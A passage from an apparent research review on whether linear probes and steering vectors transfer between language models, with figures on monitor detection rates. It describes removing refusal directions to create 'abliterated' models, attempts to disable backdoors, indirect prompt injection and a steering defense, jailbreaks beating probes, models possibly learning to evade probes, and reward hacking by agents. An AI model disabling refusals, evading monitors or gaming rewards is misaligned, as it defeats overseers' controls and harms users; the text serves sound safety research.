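For truthfulness and sentiment, translated probes kept 81 to 91% of the native above-chance AUROC, and translated mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the native steering effect. Steering kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of the 12 cases, all except sentiment from Llama to Qwen. For "unknown", probes kept 89 to 96% and steering kept 30 to 79%. These steering figures overstate how well steering transfers, because a random direction with the same side effect also made the models decline more often. Subtracting the random direction's effect from both the translated and native effects lowers the range to about 14 to 71%.

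However, nine of the first twelve cases were inconclusive by the rules Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. They required a ratio of at least 0.8 to call a direction strongly shared and one below 0.5 to call it weakly shared, and most of the steering ratios fell in between. Only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma counted as shared for the probe but not for steering. Two sentiment cases, both into Qwen, counted as shared for the probe and for steering. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the result as a tendency.

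The twelve cases also amount to far fewer than twelve independent tests. Each of the three models appears in eight of them, so one unusual model can affect most of the results. Gemma is an obvious candidate because its mean differences detect hardly anything.

How well steering transfers also depends on the choice of vector. When Sadeghi and Becker used the direction at λ = 10τ for both probing and steering, the probe ratios stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0. For truthfulness, steering transferred about as well as probing in three pairs of models, with ratios close to 1, but the ratios were 0.4 to 0.5 in the other three. For sentiment, the translated 10τ direction steered more strongly than the translated mean difference in all six pairs, which is a reason to try other directions besides the mean difference when transferring a steering vector.

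### The ceiling on AUROC

An AUROC can't exceed 1, which compresses differences between good probes. The separation measure d′ has no such limit. It is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, in standard deviations of the scores within a class. If both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread, then

d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and a translated one 0.90. The translated probe keeps 0.40/0.47 = 85% of the above-chance AUROC. But the values of d′ are 2.66 and 1.81, so it keeps only 68% of the separation.

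On this scale, Sadeghi and Becker's translated probes kept 65 to 79% of the native separation for truthfulness and sentiment, much closer to the steering figures. Probes still did better than steering vectors in all six cases for truthfulness, but in only three of the six for sentiment. For "unknown", where the native probes were further from the ceiling, the translated probes kept 82 to 92% and did better in every pair. The ceiling therefore explains much of the apparent gap for sentiment and less of it for the other two concepts. The comparison is still approximate because d′ and a steering effect are different quantities.

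By the same arithmetic, a probe can still classify well when its direction is misaligned. Suppose a translated direction is 35 degrees off, and the error points along an axis with ordinary variation and no information about the concept. The separation falls to cos 35° = 82% of its original value, which lowers an AUROC of 0.97 only to 0.94. A steering vector with the same error would lose 18% of its effect if only the component along the native direction mattered.

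In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) observed this tolerance after training probes for harmful requests on four base models and copying them unchanged to chat and reasoning models trained from those bases. The mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the class separation, more than the 82 to 86% that the rotation alone would predict. Each of these models inherited its coordinates from its base, so the result explains why AUROC changes little under rotation but not how well probes transfer between independently trained models.

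### Probes without a fitted map

Stronger evidence on independently trained models comes from Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They avoid fitting a map by describing each text through its angles to several hundred anchor texts:

rᵢ = arccos(g·gᵢ ÷ (‖g‖·‖gᵢ‖))

Here g is the vector formed by joining the activations from all of a model's layers, and gᵢ is the same vector for anchor i. A text then has the same number of coordinates in every model, whatever the model's width or depth, so a probe trained on one model's angles can score another's. Joining the layers also removes the need to decide which layers correspond between models. The new model has to process the anchors once, but needs no labels.

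Bakker and Louizos tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on trivia and safety, and a partly different group, with OLMo and Gemma models, on math. For each new model, they used the probe that had worked best on the other models in the group. These probes kept the following shares of the native above-chance AUROC:

| What the probe predicts | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model will choose | 99.1% |
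| Which answer is correct | 90.7% |
| Whether the model's response is unsafe | 85.0% |
| Whether a partly written math solution will be correct | 88.1% |

Ordinary probes copied between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and depth, performed at chance, so the transfer depended on the anchors. The shares are close to Sadeghi and Becker's despite the different method. But Bakker and Louizos did no steering, so their results support only the claim that probes transfer well.

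Probes do not always transfer well. On the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.89 for native probes, so they kept only 59% of the native probes' above-chance performance. Most of the loss came from Llama 3.2 3B, where every probe from another model was near chance although the model's own probe worked well. A transferred probe for correct math solutions also failed in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of about 0.52, compared with 0.79 for a native probe. The native probes' results show that both models represented the relevant information, even though probes from other models failed to detect it.

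Probes don't always transfer better than steering vectors, either. With maps fitted on ordinary questions, Armstrong and colleagues' refusal vector kept far more of its effect than their direction for scoring answers to ARC science questions. The two directions represent different concepts, so this isn't a fair test of probing against steering, but it does show that a change of concept or text format can matter more than whether a direction is used to probe or to steer.

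### Poor maps or different later layers

Part of the steering loss could come from the maps. Sadeghi and Becker's forward maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance in new neutral texts, but only 13 to 47% in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map that misses most of the variation in those texts could easily distort the mean difference between them. Adding task prompts to the fitting text removed the loss for Armstrong and colleagues' refusal vector, so a better map might remove much of Sadeghi and Becker's loss too.

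The type of map can matter as much as the text. *Atlas-Alignment* translated steering vectors from the features of a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder to five layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how much they raised the share of text about a chosen concept. On a scale where 100 means that all the text expresses the concept, native vectors averaged 37.8, vectors moved by a Procrustes rotation 32.2, and vectors moved by linear regression 4.6, barely above the 2.5 for random directions. Sadeghi and Becker used a Procrustes map for probing, where it did about as well as their ridge maps in 10 of 12 cases, but they didn't steer with it. Steering with it would be a simple way to test how much of the loss comes from the regression.

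Models may also differ in how their later layers use a direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering worked best where a concept's direction already pointed toward the relevant output words. At some layers, the concept was present but not aligned with the output, and steering had no effect. Steering could therefore work in one model and fail in another even if both contain the concept at matching depths.

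Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep fits this explanation. In Llama, a native probe for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28, while the native mean difference shifted the preference for true answers by 0.455 at layer 10 and 0.011 at layer 28. The permitted side effect differed between layers, but that is unlikely to account for a fortyfold drop. A probe can therefore still work when layers are matched so poorly that a steering vector would be almost useless. Sadeghi and Becker compared all three models at about 44% of their depth, so if the models use a concept at different depths, that could have lowered the steering ratios without affecting the probes.

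The two sentiment vectors translated into Gemma complicate both explanations. Their cosine similarities with Gemma's own mean-difference vector were only −0.17 and −0.02, yet they produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of the length of Gemma's own vector lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, and that the translated vectors avoid those directions. Low cosine similarity is therefore not enough to show that the map failed.

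Probes may also transfer well because they partly detect the wording of the text. Both models receive the same words, so a probe that depends on vocabulary could work in both even if they represented the concept quite differently. Tsatsos compared probes with classifiers that saw only the text. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest, but only 0.03 to 0.20 higher on a second set of prompts. A steering vector doesn't benefit from shared wording in this way, because it has to change what the model writes.

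## Repeating the same method separately in each model

If a translated probe or steering vector isn't good enough, a safety team can compute it again in the new model from the same examples. The directions found in the two models don't have to correspond as long as their effects do. For example, if a refusal vector computed in one model makes it refuse, a vector computed the same way in the new model should make that model refuse too, at a workable strength and with tolerable side effects.

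### The limit set by a single model

We can't expect a method to be more consistent across models than it is within one. Tan and colleagues measured steering within single models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each set, they computed a mean difference from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%. They added the vector at seven multiples from −1.5 to 1.5, and each time recorded the gap

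m = logit of the answer that shows the behavior − logit of the other answer

A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. A gap of 2 between two answers' logits makes the first answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second. Steerability is the slope of the best-fitting line through the values of m at the seven multiples. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

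Steerability varied widely from question to question in every set, and in several sets it was negative for almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from whether the intended answer was labeled A or B. One vector for corrigibility worked better when the intended answer was B, and one for a model's awareness of what it is worked better when it was A. Tan and colleagues had already put the intended answer under each letter equally often in the examples, so balancing them can't remove this bias.

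Failures this common can limit how closely two models agree. Suppose each model has its own vector that moves two thirds of inputs the right way, and the failures in one model are unrelated to those in the other. Both vectors then succeed on 4/9 of the inputs and both fail on 1/9, so the models respond alike on 5/9, or 56%, compared with 50% for coin flips. Interpreting a figure like 56% requires knowing how well two vectors for the same behavior agree within one model.

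### Seven kinds of prompt

Braun and colleagues provide such a comparison for Llama 2 7B Chat. They kept the model and the behaviors fixed and changed only the prompts used to compute the mean difference. Some prompts ended with the answer already filled in. Others began with an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, or with five examples of it, and several types combined these elements. All seven types produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly the best. But for the same behavior, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86.

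*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis that extends this work, reports that 29 to 43% of test samples moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. A behavior that steered well with one prompt type usually steered well with the others, and the correlation across behaviors was above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. So two models whose vectors succeed on the same behaviors but on different questions may be about as consistent with each other as one model is with itself when the prompt type changes.

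Braun and colleagues also found that a steering vector works better when the differences between its paired examples point in similar directions. The vector is the average of those differences. In a toy case, the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1) average to (4, 0), which is nearly as long as either. The differences (1, 4) and (1, −4) are just as long, but they average to (1, 0) because their larger components cancel. The cosine similarity between a single difference and the average is 0.97 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

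In the thesis, single differences were about twice as long as their average for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If r is this ratio, and the pairs deviate from the average independently, a vector computed from n pairs has a cosine similarity with the vector from unlimited pairs of about

1/√(1 + (r² − 1)/n)

For r = 4, this gives 0.63 with ten pairs and 0.93 with 100. For r = 2, ten pairs give 0.88. The estimate fits Braun's measurements, in which most behaviors needed about 100 pairs to get above 0.9 and 150 to get above 0.95. So a vector re-derived in a new model can fail just because it came from too few examples.

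Agreement among the pairs helps predict which behaviors will steer well, but raising it doesn't necessarily improve steering. When the prompts began with an instruction and left the answer blank, vectors from small samples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the final vector, but they steered no better than the rest. The pairs probably agreed because they all contained similar instructions, not because the model represented the behavior more clearly. Comparisons of agreement scores between models should therefore use the same prompt format in both.

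A related predictor is how well the steering vector separates activations with the behavior from those without it. For poorly steerable behaviors, the two groups overlapped heavily along the vector. Braun also fitted two kinds of linear classifier, which separated the groups with little or no overlap even for these behaviors. This looks like another case of a concept that a probe can read but a vector can't control, but a test on new examples would be needed to show that the classifiers had found the behavior. Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit each classifier, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are divided into two groups.

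### From two models to thirteen

Tan and colleagues ran their whole procedure in Llama 2 7B Chat and in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, after choosing the best layer for each. Largely the same behaviors were steerable in both models, and the researchers concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. The models differed more when the researchers added instructions to the test prompts. The vectors usually still worked but lost some of their effect, particularly in Qwen.

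If this holds generally, a behavior that steered well in the old model will probably steer well in the new one. But the shared pattern may come partly from the data. Ambiguous questions would produce a poor vector in any model, so two models can have the same failures without representing anything in the same way.

Researchers have tested refusal in more models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied one method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, then kept the direction that performed best on separate prompts. Removing this direction suppressed refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) removed refusal directions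 from models of four families and tested them on harmful tasks for agents. Refusal rates fell from between 29 and 85% to at most 3%.

Removing refusal this way has become popular with hobbyists. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, the usual term for a model without its refusal direction. Many of these are presumably versions of the same few originals, so the number is better evidence that the method is popular than that it works consistently across models.

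Refusal may also be an unusually easy case, because developers deliberately train it into their chat models using similar kinds of requests. It still has exceptions, such as Mistral-7B, which barely responded to its own refusal vector in Armstrong and colleagues' tests.

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) derived a direction separately in each of five models, from five developers and with 8 to 106 billion parameters, to defend against indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. The method finds the direction by comparing episodes in which the agent follows a hidden instruction with episodes in which it doesn't, then subtracts that direction wherever the agent reads a tool's output. On new attacks, the success rate fell from 21–100% to 0–17%, depending on the model. The defense was weaker when attackers tried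 only to change a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of a payment, stopping 13 of 18 such attempts.

Russinovich's recipe keeps a direction only if it passes tests, fixed in advance, of its effect and side effects. This is a sensible rule for re-deriving directions in general. Because of this filtering, success in five models is evidence that the whole recipe works, including its checks, but not that any direction fitted this way will work.

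### Re-deriving the strength

A native vector still needs a suitable strength, and findings about strength in one model may not hold in another. The table gives the strengths at which Pinto's native refusal vectors reached half their full effect in chat and in an agent. Only the ratios in the last column can be compared between rows.

| Model and direction of push | Chat | Agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
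| Llama 3.1 8B, toward refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, toward refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, toward refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B, toward refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| OLMo 2 7B, away from refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, away from refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

An operator who cut the steering strength by 38% for agents, based on the results from Gemma, would give Llama about half the strength it needs. The increase in Llama is less certain than the large decreases, because it was no longer statistically clear when Pinto left out the highest strengths. But even if the true change in Llama were zero, a rule based on Gemma would still be wrong for it.

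### Other steering methods in 36 models

The widest comparison found much less consistency. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) examined three methods that their inventors had tried on only a few models. Two of these are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. A model that reads five pairs such as "hot, cold" can infer that it should give opposites. A task vector is the activation at one layer after the model has read such a prompt. The researcher substitutes it for the activation on a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream.

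Da Silva and colleagues tested these vectors on eleven tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation, in up to 36 models from 14 families. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs in which a vector recovered a given share of the accuracy the model reaches with five examples.

| Vector | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
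| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The default settings caused many of the failures. In Mistral 7B v0.3, for example, the function vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, although the method is based on the assumption that a handful of heads carry the information about the task. Searching over the number of heads and the vector's strength more than doubled the share of combinations that recovered 90% of the accuracy.

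The search also makes the vectors look better than they are. It covered eight head counts and eight strengths at every layer, or about 2,000 combinations in a 32-layer model, and the table uses the best result. Each test had only 50 word pairs, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and some of the best results are partly luck. Even with this advantage, about a quarter of the function vectors never recovered half of the accuracy.

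Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural difference that explained which models failed. Post-training helped function vectors on average but hurt task vectors. Task vectors worked better in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

The third method that Da Silva and colleagues tested, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing a model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer. On TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26 to 32%. The paper that introduced DoLa had reported results only for that Llama generation. Of the nine other models tested, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse. DoLa relies on factual answers gaining probability gradually through the layers, but in most of the models, correct and incorrect answers gained probability at the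 same layer.

None of these methods uses a mean difference to control a trait such as sentiment or refusal, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary steering vectors. They still suggest that a study of only a few models, like Tan and colleagues' study of two, could easily miss this kind of variation.

### Backdoors in 16 models

A method can also fail in much the same way across models. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They wanted to protect users of abliterated models, since whoever removes a model's refusal direction could also add a backdoor. They derived their main direction from six questions that Anthropic researchers had used to build probes for backdoored models.

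Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but users who suspect a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

The better result with the trigger suggests that at least some of these models had a usable direction that the six questions, which were designed for detection rather than control, didn't reveal. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to written answers. A researcher who used only such benchmarks, without comparing the results against random directions, might have reported that the method worked.

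### One direction, four behaviors

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector to steer toward four different behaviors, one of them negative sentiment, at four different strengths. At each strength, the vector steers toward one behavior and not the others. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated third task. These results challenge the usual assumption in comparisons of steering vectors that a direction has one meaning and that increasing the strength produces more of the same effect.

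The nonlinear parts of a network make this possible. For example, three neurons in a later layer might respond to the strength a once it passes 1, 2 and 3, and the network might combine them as

max(0, a − 1) − 2·max(0, a − 2) + max(0, a − 3)

The result is 0 up to a steering strength of a = 1, rises to 1 at a = 2, and is 0 again from a = 3 onward. If the result controls sentiment, the vector changes sentiment only at strengths near 2. Other combinations of neurons could respond to the same vector at other strengths.

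If the behavior a steering vector produces depends on its strength, testing each model at a single strength could show two different behaviors, or an effect in one model and none in the other, even when the models respond similarly over the full range. A label such as "refusal" would need to specify the range of strengths it applies to.

Defenders of the linear view can reply that gradient descent adjusted thousands of numbers in Hewitt's vector until it had four separate effects, and that the resulting direction may be one that ordinary text never produces. A mean difference, by contrast, is computed by averaging real activations, and nobody has optimized it to change its meaning.

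Hewitt anticipates this reply and sees no reason to call mean differences or sparse autoencoder directions more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. Averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are also odd objects, and the trained vectors steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt argues that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

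The defenders are right that one specially trained vector proves only that such directions exist, not that they are common or that ordinary mean differences behave the same way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Pinto also tested a mean-difference-style vector, and its effect reversed as its strength increased. In an agent built on OLMo 2 7B, the effect on refusal rose to 0.995, out of a maximum of 1, at strength 30 and fell to about zero at strength 43. But the agent's output was incoherent by then, so the vector had broken the model rather than begun to control a different behavior.

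Still, the reply is weaker than it seems. Braun and colleagues computed mean differences for the same behavior from different prompt types, and these were sometimes almost at right angles to each other, so averaging real activations doesn't single out one natural direction either. And if trained vectors steer better, safety teams have good reason to use them, and the reply no longer applies if they do. A more informative test would take ordinary mean differences in several models, raise the strength step by step, and score the output for many behaviors besides the intended one. Until someone does this, linearity is a reasonable approximation only over the strengths that a team has tested.

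### Predicting where steering will work

Re-deriving vectors for each model would take less work if researchers could tell beforehand which ones will succeed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* scores how well a model's own output step can decode a concept from the activations at each layer. In five models, a concept's highest score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. In three models, the highest score also predicted how much steering a vector produced relative to the damage it did, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65.

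Some of these correlations rest on few cases. A correlation of 0.86 in a Qwen model comes from 13 groups of concepts, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.6 to 0.96. The measured effects are changes in the probability of particular words, so the score may be less useful for behaviors that appear only over a long answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* shows that steering can succeed even when the score is low.

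The correlations also address a slightly different problem from the safety team's, because they measure how well a score ranks many concepts within one model, whereas the team wants to know whether steering one behavior will work in a new model. A score could rank concepts perfectly within Llama and within Qwen even if the same value went with strong steering in one and weak steering in the other. The right test would fit the relationship between score and effect on several older models, then use it to predict the effect of steering one behavior in a new model.

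*Look Before You Steer* (2026) applies a similar idea to autoencoder features. It uses three measures taken before steering to predict the strength each feature will need. It мainly studies Gemma 2 and uses Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to check other architectures.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to predict whether a particular steering attempt will succeed before the model finishes its answer. This would be useful for vectors that fail on a third of inputs, because an operator could change the strength or switch to another safeguard when steering is likely to fail. But if the predictor uses a model's activations, a team would have to translate or retrain it for each new model, as with any other probe.

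## What inconsistency means for safety controls

How consistent a tool has to be depends on what a safety team uses it for. A steering vector used to suppress a behavior in deployment has to work on nearly every input that would otherwise produce it, without making the model worse at other tasks. The mean-difference vectors that Braun and colleagues tested moved about a third of samples in the wrong direction, even in the model they came from. A researcher can still count such a vector as a success because its average effect is in the right direction, but an operator can't, since attackers can look for the inputs on which it fails.

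Flagging a behavior with a probe is easier than changing the behavior. The probe doesn't alter the model's answers, so its errors are missed cases and false alarms rather than damaged text. Its direction can be somewhat wrong as long as dangerous texts still score above harmless ones, but its threshold must also suit the new model's scores.

Researchers also treat findings from small open models as evidence about larger closed ones. This requires neither a map nor a matching direction, only that the same method would give the same kind of result in the larger model. The sample size that matters is then the number of models, not the number of prompts. Suppose a method has worked in all n models that researchers tried. If those models were independent random draws, the share of all models in which it fails could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

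f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

f is 45% for the five models in which Russinovich's defense against prompt injection worked, and 21% for the 13 chat models in which Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal. The real uncertainty is larger, because models from one developer aren't independent and the closed systems differ from the open ones in size and training.

### The argument for reusing a control

Someone who moves a tested control into a new model and expects it to work there relies on four premises:

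1. The control worked in model A.
2. The map preserves its effect on the test prompts.
3. The test prompts resemble the dangerous cases.
4. The new model has no other route to the behavior.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four premises, given the ones before it, can be only about 66% sure that all four hold. The control might still work if one premise fails, but the argument would no longer be a reason to expect that.

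There is good evidence that controls on refusal work in their original model, but the evidence for controls with broader goals is patchier. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against models steered toward safety, either in general or in one domain. With mean-difference vectors, the success rate often stayed close to the unsteered model's, even in the domain the vector was made for, so translating such a vector perfectly to another model would only reproduce a weak control.

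It is easy to check whether a map preserves an intervention's effect on test prompts, and Armstrong and colleagues' results for refusal are encouraging when the text used to fit the map covers the relevant subject. The same maps can transfer harmful interventions as easily as protective ones, including directions that disable refusal.

The premise that test prompts resemble the dangerous cases has much less support, and it can fail even before anyone changes the model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks fail to generalize to important kinds of production traffic. They tested long prompts, multi-turn conversations, and attackers who adapt to the defense. New probe designs helped with long prompts, but broad generalization also required diverse training data.

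Translation makes this worse if the team fits the map on text from the same source as its test prompts, because the map will then be most accurate on those prompts. Suppose 80% of attacks resemble the test prompts, and a translated vector blocks 95% of those and 40% of the rest. The vector blocks 84% of attacks overall, but an attacker who discovers the other kind can use only that kind and will succeed in 60% of attempts.

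The last premise concerns only the new model, so evidence about maps cannot establish it. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever either of two activation entries, x or y, exceeds 1. In model A, y never exceeds 1, so a vector that lowers x stops every harmful answer. In model B, some prompts raise y to 2. A perfect map gives model B a vector that lowers x just as well, and the transfer ratio is 1 on prompts that raise only x, but the vector stops none of the harmful answers caused by y. A larger model may well have routes to harmful answers that a smaller one lacks, and a map can transfer only what the team found in the smaller model.

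Finding other routes takes a deliberate search in the new model, and ordinary test scores can miss them. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Unlike steering vectors, these methods change the weights, but in both cases a behavior that no longer appears in tests may still be available to someone who asks differently.

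### Translation as a first draft

Supporters of translation can reply that nobody has to take these premises on trust. They see a translated control as a first version that takes little work to make, which the team tests in the new model and replaces if it fails.

The best evidence for this approach comes from tests on updated versions of the same model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested the unchanged probes after altering the models. The alterations were either quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, or fine-tuning with small added components called adapters. AUROC fell by at least 0.05, which Duan counted as a large drop, in 1 to 3% of cases after quantization and in 43 to 54% after fine-tuning, so a probe copied into a fine-tuned version of its own model often needs repair.

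Duan repaired the probes by fitting a map from the updated model's activations back to the original's, using unlabeled prompts, and applying the old probes to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, under a lenient criterion that counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. The typical repair was much better than the criterion required. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the map restored them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes worse. Independently trained models should be harder to align than a model and its update, so this success rate is probably an upper limit for them.

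The reply is reasonable, but translating a vector from another model saves only the smaller part of the work. Armstrong and colleagues' native refusal vector needed only 32 prompts, and testing takes many more. If a control stops the behavior on all 300 test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A team with the resources for a proper test can usually build a native vector too, and has little reason not to try both.

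Translation has a clearer advantage when labels are expensive, or when a team is about to deploy a new model and needs a temporary control. The team still has to test the translated draft against new kinds of attack and search for other routes. Retesting it only on the old prompts supports the premise about the map but not the last two premises.

### What a small loss of AUROC costs a monitor

Sadeghi and Becker's translated probes kept 65 to 79% of the native separation d′ for truthfulness and sentiment. To see what this would mean for a monitor, assume that harmful and harmless texts both have normally distributed scores with the same spread. A threshold placed z standard deviations above the average harmless score then detects the following share of harmful texts:

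detection rate = Φ(d′ − z)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. For a false alarm rate of 1%, z is 2.33.

A native probe with an AUROC of 0.97 has a d′ of about 2.66. If a translated probe keeps 72% of that, its d′ is 1.92 and its AUROC is 0.91. This loss has a large effect on a monitor that can tolerate few false alarms, even though the AUROC falls by only 0.06.

| False alarm rate | Detected by native probe | Detected by translated probe |
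|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 74% |
| 5% | 84% | 61% |
| 1% | 63% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 12% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the detection rate would be 28% if 65% of the separation were kept instead of 72%, and 41% if 79% were kept. AUROC hides the loss because it averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates, including rates of 30 or 50% that no operator would accept.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. At a 1% false alarm rate, each probe raises about 10,000 false alarms. The native probe catches about 630 of the dangerous conversations and the translated one about 340. Lowering the translated probe's threshold until it also catches 630 would raise its false alarm rate to 5.7%, and reviewers would have about 57,000 false alarms to check.

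These figures assume that the team sets a new threshold for the new model. If it keeps the old one and every score in the new model is half a standard deviation lower, the translated probe's detection rate falls from 34% to 18%. If every score is half a standard deviation higher, detection rises to 54%, but the false alarm rate more than triples, to 3.4%. The AUROC is 0.91 in both cases. The team needs no dangerous examples to reset the threshold, only enough harmless traffic from the new model. With 1,000 harmless texts, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate depends on the ten highest scores, so 10,000 texts would be safer.

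Duan's measurements can test the normal assumption. The table compares the measured median loss of detection at a 1% false alarm rate with the loss the formula predicts from the median AUROC of each type of probe and the median change after an update.

| What the probe detects | AUROC before update | Change in AUROC | Loss of detection, formula (points) | Loss of detection, measured (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
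| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 10 | 10 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 13 | 12 |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 10 | 7 |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7 | 3 |

The formula is close for two of the probes and too pessimistic for the other two. The measurements are rough because no test set had more than about 150 harmless prompts, so one or two prompts determined the 1% threshold. They still confirm that a change of one or two hundredths in AUROC can make a monitor miss an additional tenth of the dangerous cases. The AUROC looked alarming for the probe that detected personal information, but that probe already caught few cases at such a strict threshold, so it could not lose many.

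### Activation monitors in use

The leading companies already use probes on their own models, usually alongside other checks that need more compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. According to *Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the probes check every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity on. Google has deployed misuse probes in Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing them with a language model that classifies requests.

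Further checks reduce the harm from false alarms, so an operator can set a looser threshold on the probe. But they can't catch dangerous cases that the probe misses. At a threshold that sends 5% of harmless traffic to the second check, the native probe from the calculation above sends 84% of dangerous cases and the translated probe sends 61%. To reach 84%, the translated probe would have to send 18% of harmless traffic, which would nearly quadruple the second check's workload.

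The companies' probes also differ in design. *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of January 2026*, another LessWrong post, compares Google's system with a similar one from Anthropic. Anthropic's probes read all layers and examine both the request and the answer, while Google's read a single middle layer and examine only the request. Existing jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google tested. Both systems are meant to detect misuse by people. Neither addresses the possibility that reinforcement learning teaches a model to evade its probes, which would create a new route of the kind that the argument for reuse assumes will not appear.

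Other monitors look for misbehavior by the model itself. One example is reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task without doing what the developer wanted, for instance by exploiting a bug in the grader. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports signs of it in 50 to 96% of runs by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for agents. The paper defines reward hacking broadly and includes copying a remembered solution when the instructions say to solve the problem independently.

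Goodfire first computed a mean-difference direction from simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. One passage described computers designed to be fast only when someone runs a speed test, and another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat. Goodfire also trained probes, which caught cases that a language model reading the agent's written reasoning had missed. The probes generalized well beyond their training data, but this doesn't show that they would work in another model. A team that wanted to use a probe from Kimi K3 in GLM 5.2 would still have to translate or retrain it and then test it.

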